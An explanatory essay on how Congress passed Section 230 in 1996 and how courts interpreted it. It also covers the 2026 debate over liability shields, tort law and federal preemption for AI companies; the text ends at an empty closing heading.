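# Section 230's passage in 1996 and the question of legislating early on AI liability

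## How Congress came to pass Section 230 in 1996

Section 230 of the Communications Act is the US law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. A restaurant owner who thinks a review on Yelp is a lie can sue the reviewer, but a suit against Yelp will nearly always fail. Congress passed the law in February 1996 as a small part of the Telecommunications Act, which rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. In *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*, the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff (2019) credits Section 230's central provision, a single sentence, with much of America's online industry.

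Americans now cite Section 230 when they argue about who should pay for the harm that AI systems do, and they draw opposite lessons from it. Most of those lessons are based on the fact that Congress legislated early, for an industry it could not yet see clearly. But Congress was also responding to a particular court ruling, and the House voted on its response about ten weeks after that ruling.

### Publishers, distributors and two New York rulings

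American defamation law has long held those who choose what they publish to a stricter standard than those who only distribute it. A newspaper decides what it prints, so it bears publisher liability. It is liable for a libel in a reader's letter much as if its own staff had written it. A bookshop owner is not expected to read every book on the shelves, so the shop bears only distributor liability. It is liable only for material that it knew, or had reason to know, was unlawful.

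Online services did not obviously belong in either group. The first important ruling on them was *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe offered its customers message boards, forums and file sharing. It also carried a newsletter called Rumorville, and a rival publication, Cubby, sued over what Rumorville had written about its business. A federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor and dismissed the claim, because the company "neither knew nor had reason to know" of the statements. The court thought it no more feasible for CompuServe to examine every publication it carried than for any other distributor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends Section 230, points out that this protection was partial. Once somebody complained about a post, the service had reason to know of it and took a legal risk by leaving it up. Cautious companies therefore had a reason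 to know as little as possible about what they carried.

Unlike its competitor CompuServe, Prodigy moderated what its users posted. It advertised itself as a family service, published content guidelines, used software to screen for obscenity and employed people who could delete messages. On its "Money Talk" board, an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. (The accusation had some basis. Porush pleaded guilty to financial crimes in 1999, and the brokerage is the one in the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.) In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, on 24 May 1995, a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher because its decisions about content amounted to "editorial control", even though that control was incomplete.

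Suppose two services carried the same libellous post without noticing it. The service that never removed anything would win, because it was a distributor that didn't know about the post. The service that deleted obscenity every day would be treated as a publisher and might lose, even though its moderators never saw the post. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by dismissing its moderators. Ron Wyden, then a Democratic congressman from Oregon and now a senator, recalled this to SiliconANGLE (2026) as a "crummy choice" between policing everything and policing nothing.

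The courts may not have firmly settled on this rule. Christopher Cox (2022), Wyden's Republican partner in writing Section 230, overstates the Prodigy decision's effect when he says in *Section 230* that it effectively overruled *Cubby*. A state trial court cannot overrule a federal one, and the New York judge distinguished the two cases by pointing to Prodigy's guidelines. Other courts might well have ruled differently in time, but Congress did not wait to see whether they would.

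### Exon's bill and the Cox–Wyden amendment

By then the Senate was worried about a different problem with the internet, pornography. In February 1995 James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, had introduced the Communications Decency Act. The bill made it a crime, punishable by jail and fines, to post "indecent" material where anyone under 18 could see it, and it covered people who merely transmitted such material as well as those who wrote it. Exon lobbied colleagues on the Senate floor with a "blue book" of pictures printed from the web. On 14 June 1995, senators voted 84 to 16 to add an amended version of the bill to the telecommunications legislation (Congressional Record, 1995).

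Many members of Congress had little experience with the internet. Cox, who is not a neutral source, cites figures from a 1996 law review article by Robert Cannon: 52% of the senators who voted for Exon's measure had no internet connection, and only 26% of House members had an email address. Patrick Leahy of Vermont, one of the sixteen senators who voted against it, later complained that the Senate had acted without a hearing, after about an hour of discussion.

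Cox and Wyden had agreed over a private lunch to look for a subject so new that neither party had a fixed position on it. The issue of online speech came up soon afterwards. They introduced their Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act on 30 June 1995, little more than two weeks after the Senate vote and five weeks after the Prodigy ruling, and it responded to both. They proposed that parents, with filtering software, should decide what children saw, in opposition to Exon's measure. They also proposed that a service should be able to remove offensive material without taking on a publisher's liability for everything it left up, contrary to the New York court's ruling.

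The House took up the proposal on 4 August, between amendments on the Justice Department's role in telephone competition and on cable television. The rules gave each side ten minutes. According to the Congressional Record, the chair asked twice whether any member wanted to speak against it, nobody did, and Wyden took the opponents' ten minutes by unanimous consent.

The Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995) shows that Cox spent much of his speaking time on the two court cases. He told the House that Prodigy had over 2 million subscribers and more than 60,000 messages a day, too many to check, yet the court had made its liability stricter because it tried to keep some of them clean. "That is backward," he said. Zoe Lofgren of California compared Exon's approach to holding a mailman responsible for the contents of a plain brown envelope. Wyden had brought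 boxes of filtering software to the floor to show that parents could already buy it. Edward Markey of Massachusetts supported the amendment, but had one reservation about its ban on any regulation of the internet by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He thought Congress might want that option once telephone, cable and internet services converged.

The amendment passed by 420 votes to 4.

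Wyden now remembers the purpose as protecting startups. "We were for the little guys," he told SiliconANGLE. That may well have been on his mind, but the speeches hardly mention small companies. They are about children, parents, and established services such as Prodigy, CompuServe and America Online. Cox calls the vote a resounding rebuke to Exon, but House members also voted for a ban on online indecency, known as the Hyde amendment, in the same bill. According to the Congressional Record, a senator complained in October 1995 that the ban was inconsistent with what Cox and Wyden had written.

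Congress as a whole adopted both measures. When negotiators from the two chambers met to reconcile their bills, 84 senators were on record against pornography, and the Senate negotiators would not expose them to the charge of changing sides. They agreed to accept Cox–Wyden if the House accepted Exon's rules, and the House negotiators did. Cox calls the deal "logrolling at its best". President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996, while objecting to the indecency rules and predicting that the courts would reject them. Congressional staff had put both measures under one title of the Act, which is why many people still call the provision "Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act", after the bill that Cox and Wyden wrote it to defeat.

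Clinton's prediction was correct. Federal courts blocked the indecency rules within months, and the Supreme Court struck them down under the First Amendment in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The Court reasoned that the rules, in trying to keep material from minors, suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. It also found that they gave any opponent a "heckler's veto," because a person who disliked a discussion could log on, announce that a 17-year-old was present, and force everyone else to say only what was fit for children. The negotiators had paired Section 230's shield for services with criminal penalties for indecent material. Section 230 was not at issue in *Reno*, so the shield stayed in force after the Court struck down the penalties.

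### What the statute provides

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, opens with Congress's finding that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". Congress then declared it US policy to keep the internet market free and to encourage tools that let users control what they receive.

Section 230(c)(1) forbids courts to treat an online service (an "interactive computer service" in the statute), or a person who uses one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from another information content provider. An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps to make unlawful content loses the protection for it. The provision does not require the service to moderate, act in good faith, or respond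 to complaints. It also does not mention distributors, so the text does not expressly settle whether a service that knows about a libel and leaves it up is liable as a distributor. A federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that it is not.

Section 230(c)(2) protects a service from liability for voluntarily restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects anyone who gives others the technical means to block such material.

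The exceptions follow in subsection (e):

- Federal criminal law applies in full, so federal prosecutors can charge a service whatever (c)(1) provides.
- Intellectual property law is unaffected, and a copyright owner can still sue.
- States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but nobody can bring a claim under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it.
- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, and similar state laws, still apply.
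- Since 2018, certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking can go ahead, along with some state prosecutions for promoting prostitution.

The clause on state law carries most of the weight. Defamation and negligence are largely matters of state law in the United States, and this clause is an instance of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It was also a late arrival. The version that the House approved in August 1995 differs from the enacted one in several places:

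| | House text, August 1995 | Enacted text, February 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information (c)(1) covers | Information from "an" information content provider | Information from "another" information content provider |
| State law | States may enforce consistent laws | The same, plus a bar on claims under inconsistent laws |
| FCC | No authority over the internet | Provision dropped |
| Communications privacy | No exception | Exception added |
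| Who counts as a service | Information services that give multiple users access by modem | Also systems and software providers, including makers of tools that filter, search or organise content |

Without the word "another", a company could have argued that the sentence protected the company's own words. Cox describes the changes made in these months only as "some final improvements".

Congress put no expiry date on the section and ordered no review of it. An amendment on television ownership that Markey offered the same August day did require a review: the FCC had to study the new rule within three years and report on whether it needed revising. Section 230 itself places only one duty on services, which Congress added in 1998: they must tell new customers that parental controls are available to buy.

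### The online world of 1995 and 1996

The internet that members of Congress could see was small and consisted mostly of subscription services. The three main ones were America Online, Prodigy and CompuServe. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that just 7% of Americans had internet access in 1996 (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). He gave no source, but his figure can be checked against a survey from the time.

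In June 1995 the Times Mirror Center, which later became the Pew Research Center, surveyed 4,005 people. Its report, *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations*, estimated that 14 million Americans, about 7% of adults, went online from home. Another 11 million did so only from work or school, bringing the total to roughly one adult in eight. Carson's number fits home users in the summer when the House voted, but it is too low for 1996 as a whole, because a later Pew Research Center survey found over one in five Americans going online by the end of that year. The correction does not weaken his point much, since *Internet and Tech*, from the Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that 42% of American adults had never heard of the internet in 1995.

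Only 3% of Americans had ever used the World Wide Web, and most people who were online did not yet depend on it. Only a third said they would miss going online "a lot", about half the proportion of computer users who said the same of their computers. Just 8% of online users had bought anything online in the previous month, and fewer than a quarter joined discussion groups, where cases like Prodigy's arose, in a typical week. But Congress could see how fast online services were growing. Subscriptions had risen from 5 million to nearly 12 million since the winter of 1994. The same survey helps explain Exon's support, as the public favoured laws to bar pornography from the internet by 52% to 41%.

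Carson reminded the senators that in 1996 Netscape made the dominant web browser, Google did not exist, and Facebook was eight years away. Richard Gephardt, who led the House Democrats in 1995 and voted for the law, now wants Congress to correct it. He told The Verge (2026) that lawmakers at the time had no idea what algorithms were. That is true of feeds that a company tunes to hold people's attention, but less true of software that sorts content, since the enacted definitions expressly include tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and that search and reorganise it. The policy clauses suggest that the drafters expected such tools to be used mainly by users and parents, as a substitute for government censorship. They did not foresee that companies would come to control the sorting.

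They also had a fair idea of the problem of volume. Prodigy was already getting 60,000 messages a day, more than it could read, and Cox's argument from that number applies just as well to the billions of posts that nobody in August 1995 could have pictured.

Section 230 drew very little notice in this period. The fight over the Telecommunications Act was among telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, which had given nearly $40 million in political contributions over the previous decade, by a Common Cause count that Marcy Kaptur of Ohio read into the House record that same August day. What public attention the internet received went to Exon and pornography. The publisher of Kosseff's book says the law has "lived mostly in the shadows" since 1996, and a 2019 review in the Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* concludes from the book that few in Congress appreciated the future they were shaping.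 Kosseff views the result favourably, arguing, in Publishers Weekly's summary, that without the protection the risk of litigation would have chilled expression and discouraged many of the services that people now use.

That verdict concerns companies that carry what other people write. The book came out in 2019, before the debate about generative AI and more than three years before ChatGPT. Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote the law, said that applications such as ChatGPT raise new questions about who is liable for unlawful content. In 2026 Wyden, who still defends Section 230, said that it should not protect AI.

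## Three views on whether Congress should settle AI liability early

If Section 230 does not protect AI, and Wyden thinks it should not, a company that builds an AI system can be held liable for harm under ordinary state law, as a carmaker or a restaurant can. Congress could leave that arrangement in place, give AI companies their own liability shield, or pass a law defining what they owe to people their products hurt. Advocates of each option cite Section 230 in support.

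### A shield before the lawsuits arrive

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, wants AI companies to know early what people can sue them for. In 2024 he warned that if Congress does not extend Section 230 to AI tools, "the ambiguity about liability will haunt developers and investors" (R Street Institute, *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*). He expected frivolous claims to pile up and do the most harm to small firms and to open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change.

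A lawsuit costs money long before a judge decides who is right, and in the United States a defendant who wins usually still pays its own lawyers. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, does not ask for an AI shield in her testimony, but she shows how much these costs can matter. *Statement of Daphne Keller* (Keller, 2026) describes two video sites, YouTube and Veoh, that faced very similar copyright suits and won on nearly identical grounds. YouTube spent more than $100 million on legal fees and survived, while Veoh went bankrupt. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so neither site could use it to end the case early. Keller puts the average total spending of an early-stage startup at $55,000 a month. An investor considering such a company has to allow for lawsuits whose cost nobody can yet estimate, and may prefer to back a larger one.

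Another argument concerns fault. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, from late 2023, criticizes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to deny Section 230's protection to generative AI. It gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza and gets one. The user wanted the libel, but under the bill the company would be liable too. Since users will always find ways around a company's rules, the institute concluded, AI companies "could not operate at all". Bailey (2023) made the same argument in *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He wrote that if a building designed by ChatGPT falls down, the people who approved and built it are responsible. He relied on Jess Miers, then at a technology trade group, who argued that ChatGPT produces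 nothing until a user prompts it and is therefore "entirely driven by third-party input".

Thierer's camp also argues from history. The R Street Institute calls Section 230 the engine of American digital innovation and thinks it has probably produced more economic growth than any other provision Congress has enacted in recent decades.

The case for a shield therefore depends on three assumptions: that early legal certainty caused the growth after 1996, that a shield would stop mostly bad lawsuits, and that the user is usually the one at fault. The third is the weakest for AI because, although it fits the Danza example, it doesn't fit a chatbot that invents an accusation in reply to an innocent question.

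Reason has softened its position since. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, accepts that Section 230 may not protect AI developers in most cases. She asks only that Congress not rule out the protection in all cases, so that courts can work out the details. Miers, now a law professor, has reversed her main position and says that developers at least partly create what their chatbots write. She still finds it hard to justify liability where a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects that AI will eventually need its own immunity. Such an immunity would be much narrower than Section 230(c)(1), which protects a service whether or not it takes any care.

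Thierer still wants early protection, but now seeks it mainly through limits on state law. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, urged a House subcommittee to stop states from regulating how companies develop advanced AI models. He left room for new federal rules, including "tailored liability rules", and said states could still apply their general laws to harmful uses. In March 2026 he praised the White House's proposed national framework in R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. That framework would partly shield developers. It recommends that states not hold them liable when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. In R Street Institute's *The AI Industry Is Steaming Toward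 A Legal Iceberg*, Thierer says AI companies do not lobby for more protection because they would rather not raise Section 230 with lawmakers, many of whom would answer "We should gut it".

### Ordinary law, case by case

Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, defends Section 230 for platforms but opposes anything like it for AI. Its paper *Sorry Sydney*, written in early 2023 and named after the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, argues that a new technology should face "the default rules that we already have". Under those rules, companies have a general duty of care and pay for the harm they do. With no broader AI law in place, the group saw tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence and defamation) as one of the few checks on reckless products. It argued that a liability shield would let companies keep the profits from AI while everybody else bore the costs.

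Public Knowledge concedes that large companies can afford litigation better than small ones, but argues that a national restaurant chain can also defend a food-poisoning suit better than a family restaurant, and nobody wants to weaken small restaurants' liability for that reason. This is a good answer when the claims have merit, but it doesn't address the problem of a company like Veoh, which won its case and went bankrupt anyway.

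Courts develop ordinary liability law by deciding disputes. Someone who has suffered harm sues. The judge decides whether the company owed that person a duty of care, and a jury usually decides whether the company failed to meet that duty and whether the failure caused the harm. If the case is appealed, the higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. Later judges apply the ruling to similar cases or explain why a new case is different, and after enough cases the rule becomes fairly clear. Legislators don't have to predict anything, because each ruling addresses an injury that someone says has already happened.

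Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families suing social media and AI companies, cited *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) to senators in March 2026 (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). In that case, New York's highest court let a motorist sue the manufacturer over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Precedents from the stagecoach era had mostly limited such claims to the manufacturer's direct customers. Bergman's broader economic argument is that companies that have to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them. He said that years of bad press and angry hearings had given social media executives no such reason.

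This method is slow, and it starts only after somebody gets hurt. Bergman himself told the senators that if they waited for the courts, "more kids are going to die". It is also uneven, since courts in different states can reach different answers, and an early ruling may be as perverse as *Stratton Oakmont*. Keller doubts that judges would ever produce a clear body of rules for platforms if Section 230 disappeared. Claims vary by state and facts vary by platform, so a plaintiff could nearly always argue that no earlier case applied.

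Liability rules sometimes never develop. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that American law still defines liability for faulty software poorly. Most disputes end in private settlements or depend on the licence terms that customers accept before using a program. The paper quotes two legal scholars who knew of no court that had treated an engineer's failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. This is probably the most serious problem for Public Knowledge's position, because courts make law only from the cases that reach judgment, and a rich defendant can settle the ones it expects to lose.

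Public Knowledge was open to reconsidering its answer if the benefits of AI became apparent and frivolous suits seemed to be holding them back. The author, who in 2023 thought ChatGPT mostly "a fun toy", would have trouble denying today that the benefits are apparent. Thierer and Public Knowledge really disagree about a factual question, whether frivolous suits are holding those benefits back.

### An early law that assigns responsibility

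Carson also wants Congress to act early, but to hold AI companies accountable rather than protect them. His advocacy group campaigns for AI safeguards, and he argued for them in his Senate testimony on 18 March 2026. The hearing, "Liability or Deniability?", marked Section 230's thirtieth anniversary.

Carson offered two accounts of what had gone wrong. In one, Congress needed only the protection for moderation in Section 230(c)(2), and should have left liability for users' posts to the courts. In the other, Congress wrote a defensible law and the judges in *Zeran* ruined it by abolishing distributor liability. Under questioning he leaned towards the first, but his main argument is compatible with both. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning a law that determines who will govern an industry rather than how they should govern it. Congress took most decisions about how services should handle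 a libel or a threat away from state courts and legislatures without making those decisions itself, which left them largely to the companies. Carson thinks the first meta-law for a technology is often the last major law, because it also determines who has the power to resist later corrections.

He describes two kinds of stagnation that followed, one in the courts and one in the legislatures. Judges dismissed cases under Section 230 before asking what a careful platform would have done, so they never developed rules on that question. Federal law displaced state statutes before anyone could see how they worked, and Congress could not create a new legal framework without first removing the old one, which had become politically untouchable.

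Carson says Congress would repeat the history of Section 230 if it preempted state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Injured people would lose their state claims, and courts would have no reason to develop a law of AI liability. Carson had made the same criticism in *A New Section 230* (2025), a few months after the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

A preemption law would repeat 1996 only if it blocked ordinary tort claims, and that depends heavily on how Congress drafts the clause defining which state laws it overrides. Carson told the senators that the proposals made in Congress so far amounted to immunity. But Thierer's version would block state rules written specifically for AI development and leave general law in force, so a family could still sue for negligence.

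In return for any preemption, Carson asks for a real federal framework, and suggests what it could contain:

- Federal agencies would set liability standards for different categories of risk, and could change them as the technology changed without waiting for a new statute.
- Independent auditors would examine AI systems. Companies that submitted to review could gain an advantage in selling to the government, and some legal protection.
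- AI companies would have to carry liability insurance, priced by how capable and how risky their systems were. Victims would get compensation, and insurers would charge careless companies more.

Carson says that none of this requires Congress to forecast what AI will be like in ten years. That is largely true, but his plan still relies on predictions that auditors will know what to look for, that insurers can price risks with little history of losses, and that agencies will keep their standards up to date. He also proposed no date on which Congress would have to review the arrangement. Carson fears that an early grant of immunity would be hard to undo, and the R Street Institute could make a similar argument against his plan. It warned in 2023 that an AI agency, once created, would multiply its rules and never go away, whether or not it was useful.

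None of the other three witnesses took up Carson's point about preemption, but Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia raised the underlying problem by asking whether anything Congress did now would be obsolete in ten years. Keller said the risk was high, but that AI, unlike platforms, would fall under the more flexible common law, because Section 230 probably would not cover what AI systems generate. Bergman also favoured letting the courts adapt. Nadine Farid Johnson, of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, agreed that the risk was high and wanted laws that would be useful whatever came next, such as limits on data collection and protection for independent researchers who study AI developers. Carson replied that Congress did need to legislate, but flexibly, and should not have handed out "a get-out-of-jail-free card" before it understood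 the industry.

The senators did not divide by party. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, doubted that government was smart enough or fast enough to regulate AI, and looked to tort law to create standards. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, also seemed to prefer leaving the question to courts over having a senator guess now and learn thirty years later whether the guess was right. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, objected that Congress could not give up its power just because technology moves quickly. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress reauthorises the Federal Aviation Administration every five years, although flying has changed far less than the internet. His example helps Carson because it shows Congress revising a law on a schedule instead of waiting for consensus.

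### One national rulebook or many

Most supporters of preemption say that companies selling one product nationwide need one set of rules; they do not describe preemption as immunity. In September 2025 Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York, and the bills defined basic terms such as "high risk" and "artificial intelligence" differently. He also argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge the most powerful models. Some Democrats share part of this concern. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado called on Congress to preempt laws like the one his own state had passed.

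Carson is unmoved by complaints about compliance from AI developers that are among the best-funded companies in the world. Thierer (2025) worries instead about small developers. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, he asks lawmakers to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces hundreds of definitions, compliance requirements and "liability threats".

Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that state AI laws are not much of a patchwork, because those already passed increasingly work as national standards. Thierer largely agrees about the facts, since he complains that when one or two large states regulate, companies everywhere have to follow the strictest rule. If so, companies have something close to a single rulebook, and the dispute is over whether California or Congress should write it. His case is stronger where state laws conflict, or where a small firm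 has to read them all to find out whether they do.

Some supporters would preempt state law only temporarily. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a coalition of groups, asks for a limited period of preemption while Congress develops a lasting framework, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a similar House draft. StateScoop reports that Thierer has cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. That act barred new state taxes on internet access and online sales for three years, but Congress kept renewing the ban and in 2016 made it permanent for internet access. A time limit gives Congress a chance to reconsider preemption but does not guarantee that states will regain their powers.

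By 2026 many people on both sides agreed that there should be no preemption without a national framework, a formula that Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) calls "deviously simple". They still disagree about what counts as such a framework. Carson, quoted in MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, dismissed the White House's version as "Mad Max for the AI industry". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged a later House bill the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* objected instead to preemption that was too weak, and urged companies to refuse a rumoured deal that would trade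 new online safety duties for "Swiss cheese" preemption.

The November 2026 elections have made a one-sided law of either kind less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but their bills will still have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato Institute).

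## What Section 230's record shows about legislating early

Later regret about Section 230 may come from the wording Congress chose or from how judges interpreted it, and not necessarily from its decision to legislate early. The most important ruling came only 21 months after President Clinton signed the law in 1996.

### Zeran v. America Online

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of an America Online (AOL) bulletin board advertised T-shirts joking about the attack. The user told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran received abusive calls and death threats. AOL assured him that it would remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and similar posts kept appearing. By the end of the month he was getting a call about every two minutes. He couldn't easily change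 the number because he used it for his business.

Nobody identified the poster. Zeran sued AOL in 1996, after Section 230 had taken effect, so he could no longer argue that AOL was liable as a publisher. He argued instead that it was liable as a distributor, because it knew about the posts from his complaints.

The federal appeals court in Virginia ruled for AOL in November 1997. Judge Harvie Wilkinson cited a leading treatise on tort law that used "publication" for any act of passing on a libel and called distributors "secondary publishers". He therefore read distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability, which Section 230(c)(1) forbids. He also reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, as Zeran wanted, the safest course for a service would be to delete whatever anyone complained about, libellous or not. It might also stop looking for bad posts, since each one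 it found would add to its risk.

After *Zeran*, an online service that ignores a victim's complaint cannot be held liable, even though a bookshop can be if it keeps selling a book it knows to be libellous. State and federal courts across the country adopted the ruling.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, blames Congress as well as the judges. To overturn the Prodigy decision, Congress only had to say that moderating some posts does not make a service the publisher of the rest. It went further and barred courts from treating a service as a publisher at all, without saying whether they could still treat it as a distributor. It then enacted the provision alongside James Exon's indecency rules, which had nearly the opposite aim.

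In Rozenshtein's view, Wilkinson made this worse by overlooking where the law came from. The Prodigy judge had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories, and Congress was responding to that judge, regardless of what was in the treatise. Wilkinson also thought Congress wanted to minimise government interference with online speech, which is hard to believe because Congress had just made indecent posts a crime. Justice Clarence Thomas has added that Exon's rules penalised the knowing display of indecent material to children. That is a form of distributor liability, and Congress is unlikely to have created it in one part of the Act while abolishing it in another.

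Defenders think the *Zeran* court read the law correctly. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, calls the idea that Congress merely brought distributor liability online "a bogus meme that will never die". He points out that critics argue about the word "publisher" but overlook "speaker" in the same sentence. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden both told Kosseff that Wilkinson got it right, and in comments to the FCC in 2020 they argued that the section does not allow a negligence standard. Their statements are good evidence of what the two of them wanted, but weaker evidence of what 420 House members thought they were voting for, and weaker still for the senators who had backed Exon.

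On the text alone, the dispute over whether Section 230 bars distributor liability looks close, which reflects poorly on the drafting. Congress could have avoided the dispute without foresight, because Cox had described *Cubby* and its distributor rule on the House floor. One more sentence, either keeping that rule or displacing it, would have settled the question for Judge Wilkinson in *Zeran*.

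Timing better explains the confusion over recommendation algorithms. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had helped Islamic State by recommending its videos. Three justices said during oral argument that they were confused, Justice Elena Kagan called Section 230 "a pre-algorithm statute", and the Court decided the case on other grounds. Cox and Wyden had filed a brief in Google's favour, arguing that recommendation systems descend from the sorting tools Congress had in mind in 1996. The enacted definitions do cover such tools, but the tools were marginal then, and nobody in Congress debated who should be liable if one of them picked out something dangerous.

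### What the law may have bought

The best-known case for the law's economic benefits is *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), by the legal scholar Anupam Chander. Chander thinks the usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success, capital and good universities, are incomplete, because other rich countries had both. In his account, American judges and legislators changed the law around 2000 to favour internet companies, much as nineteenth-century judges had adapted the common law to help industry. Companies in Europe and Asia faced stricter liability for their users' posts, less flexible copyright law and stronger privacy rules.

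If Chander is right, American law as a whole gave American companies an advantage. We can't tell from his comparison how much of that advantage came from Section 230, because the other rules differed too.

There is better evidence on investment for copyright law than for Section 230. In August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the cable company Cablevision would not directly infringe copyright by letting customers record programmes on its remote servers. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), the economist Josh Lerner compared how venture investment in cloud companies changed after the ruling in the United States and in Europe, where the ruling did not apply. He estimated that the ruling brought in an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

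A technology trade group commissioned the study. The financial crisis also arrived a few weeks after the ruling, so the comparison with Europe holds only if the crisis affected both places similarly. Still, the result supports Adam Thierer's belief that investors respond to legal certainty. It gives less support to his preferred method, because the certainty came from judges applying existing law to a dispute, which is how Public Knowledge wants AI liability to develop.

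Congress adopted a different rule for copyright two years after Section 230. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a service that hosts users' material is protected from damages only if it does not know that the material infringes copyright and does not ignore obvious signs that it does. The service must also remove material promptly when a copyright owner sends a proper notice, and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A user who thinks a notice is wrong can send a counter-notice, and the service restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

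This is close to the system that Wilkinson feared, and some of what he predicted has happened. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, sampled more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated notices to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question, and more than a quarter were of doubtful validity for other reasons. A similar system for libel would probably do worse, because a machine can compare two songs but cannot tell whether a restaurant gave somebody food poisoning.

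Yet YouTube grew into one of the largest sites in the world under the copyright rule, so a conditional shield does not rule out a business built on users' uploads. Veoh, however, went bankrupt under the same rule. Both companies also had Section 230's protection for everything other than intellectual property, and nobody can say how either would have done without it.

Every large claim about the law's benefits is hard to test because nobody has observed an America that went online without Section 230. The European Union chose a knowledge-based rule for hosts in 2000 and produced few large platforms, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. Many defenders compare the law with a world in which every service faced publisher liability, as Prodigy did. If other courts had followed *Cubby* instead, American services would have faced distributor liability, which is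 much milder. No study has measured how the internet under distributor liability would have differed from the one that developed under Section 230.

### Claims the law defeated

In *Doe v. Backpage* (2016), three women sued the classified-advertising site Backpage, which traffickers had used to sell them for sex when they were minors. They alleged that Backpage had not only carried the advertisements but also designed its rules to help traffickers, for instance by accepting anonymous payments and removing the photo data that could show where and when pictures were taken. The federal appeals court in Boston held that these were decisions about how to publish other people's content, which Section 230 protected even if the allegations were true. The judges wrote that if the harm outweighed the value of the protection, "the remedy is through legislation, not through litigation."

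Defenders reply that critics blame Section 230 for much speech that the First Amendment protects anyway. Most false claims about vaccines and most hateful opinions are lawful, so nobody could win damages from a platform for carrying them even if Congress repealed the section. The Constitution also limits liability for unlawful material. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents.

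That answers many grievances, but not these two cases. The First Amendment does not protect an advertisement for sex with a child, and it generally does not prevent a private person like Zeran from suing over a damaging falsehood that a company knew about and left up. Section 230's effect beyond the First Amendment is largest for people like these plaintiffs, who have a plausible claim under ordinary law and somebody to complain to.

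### Correction by Congress

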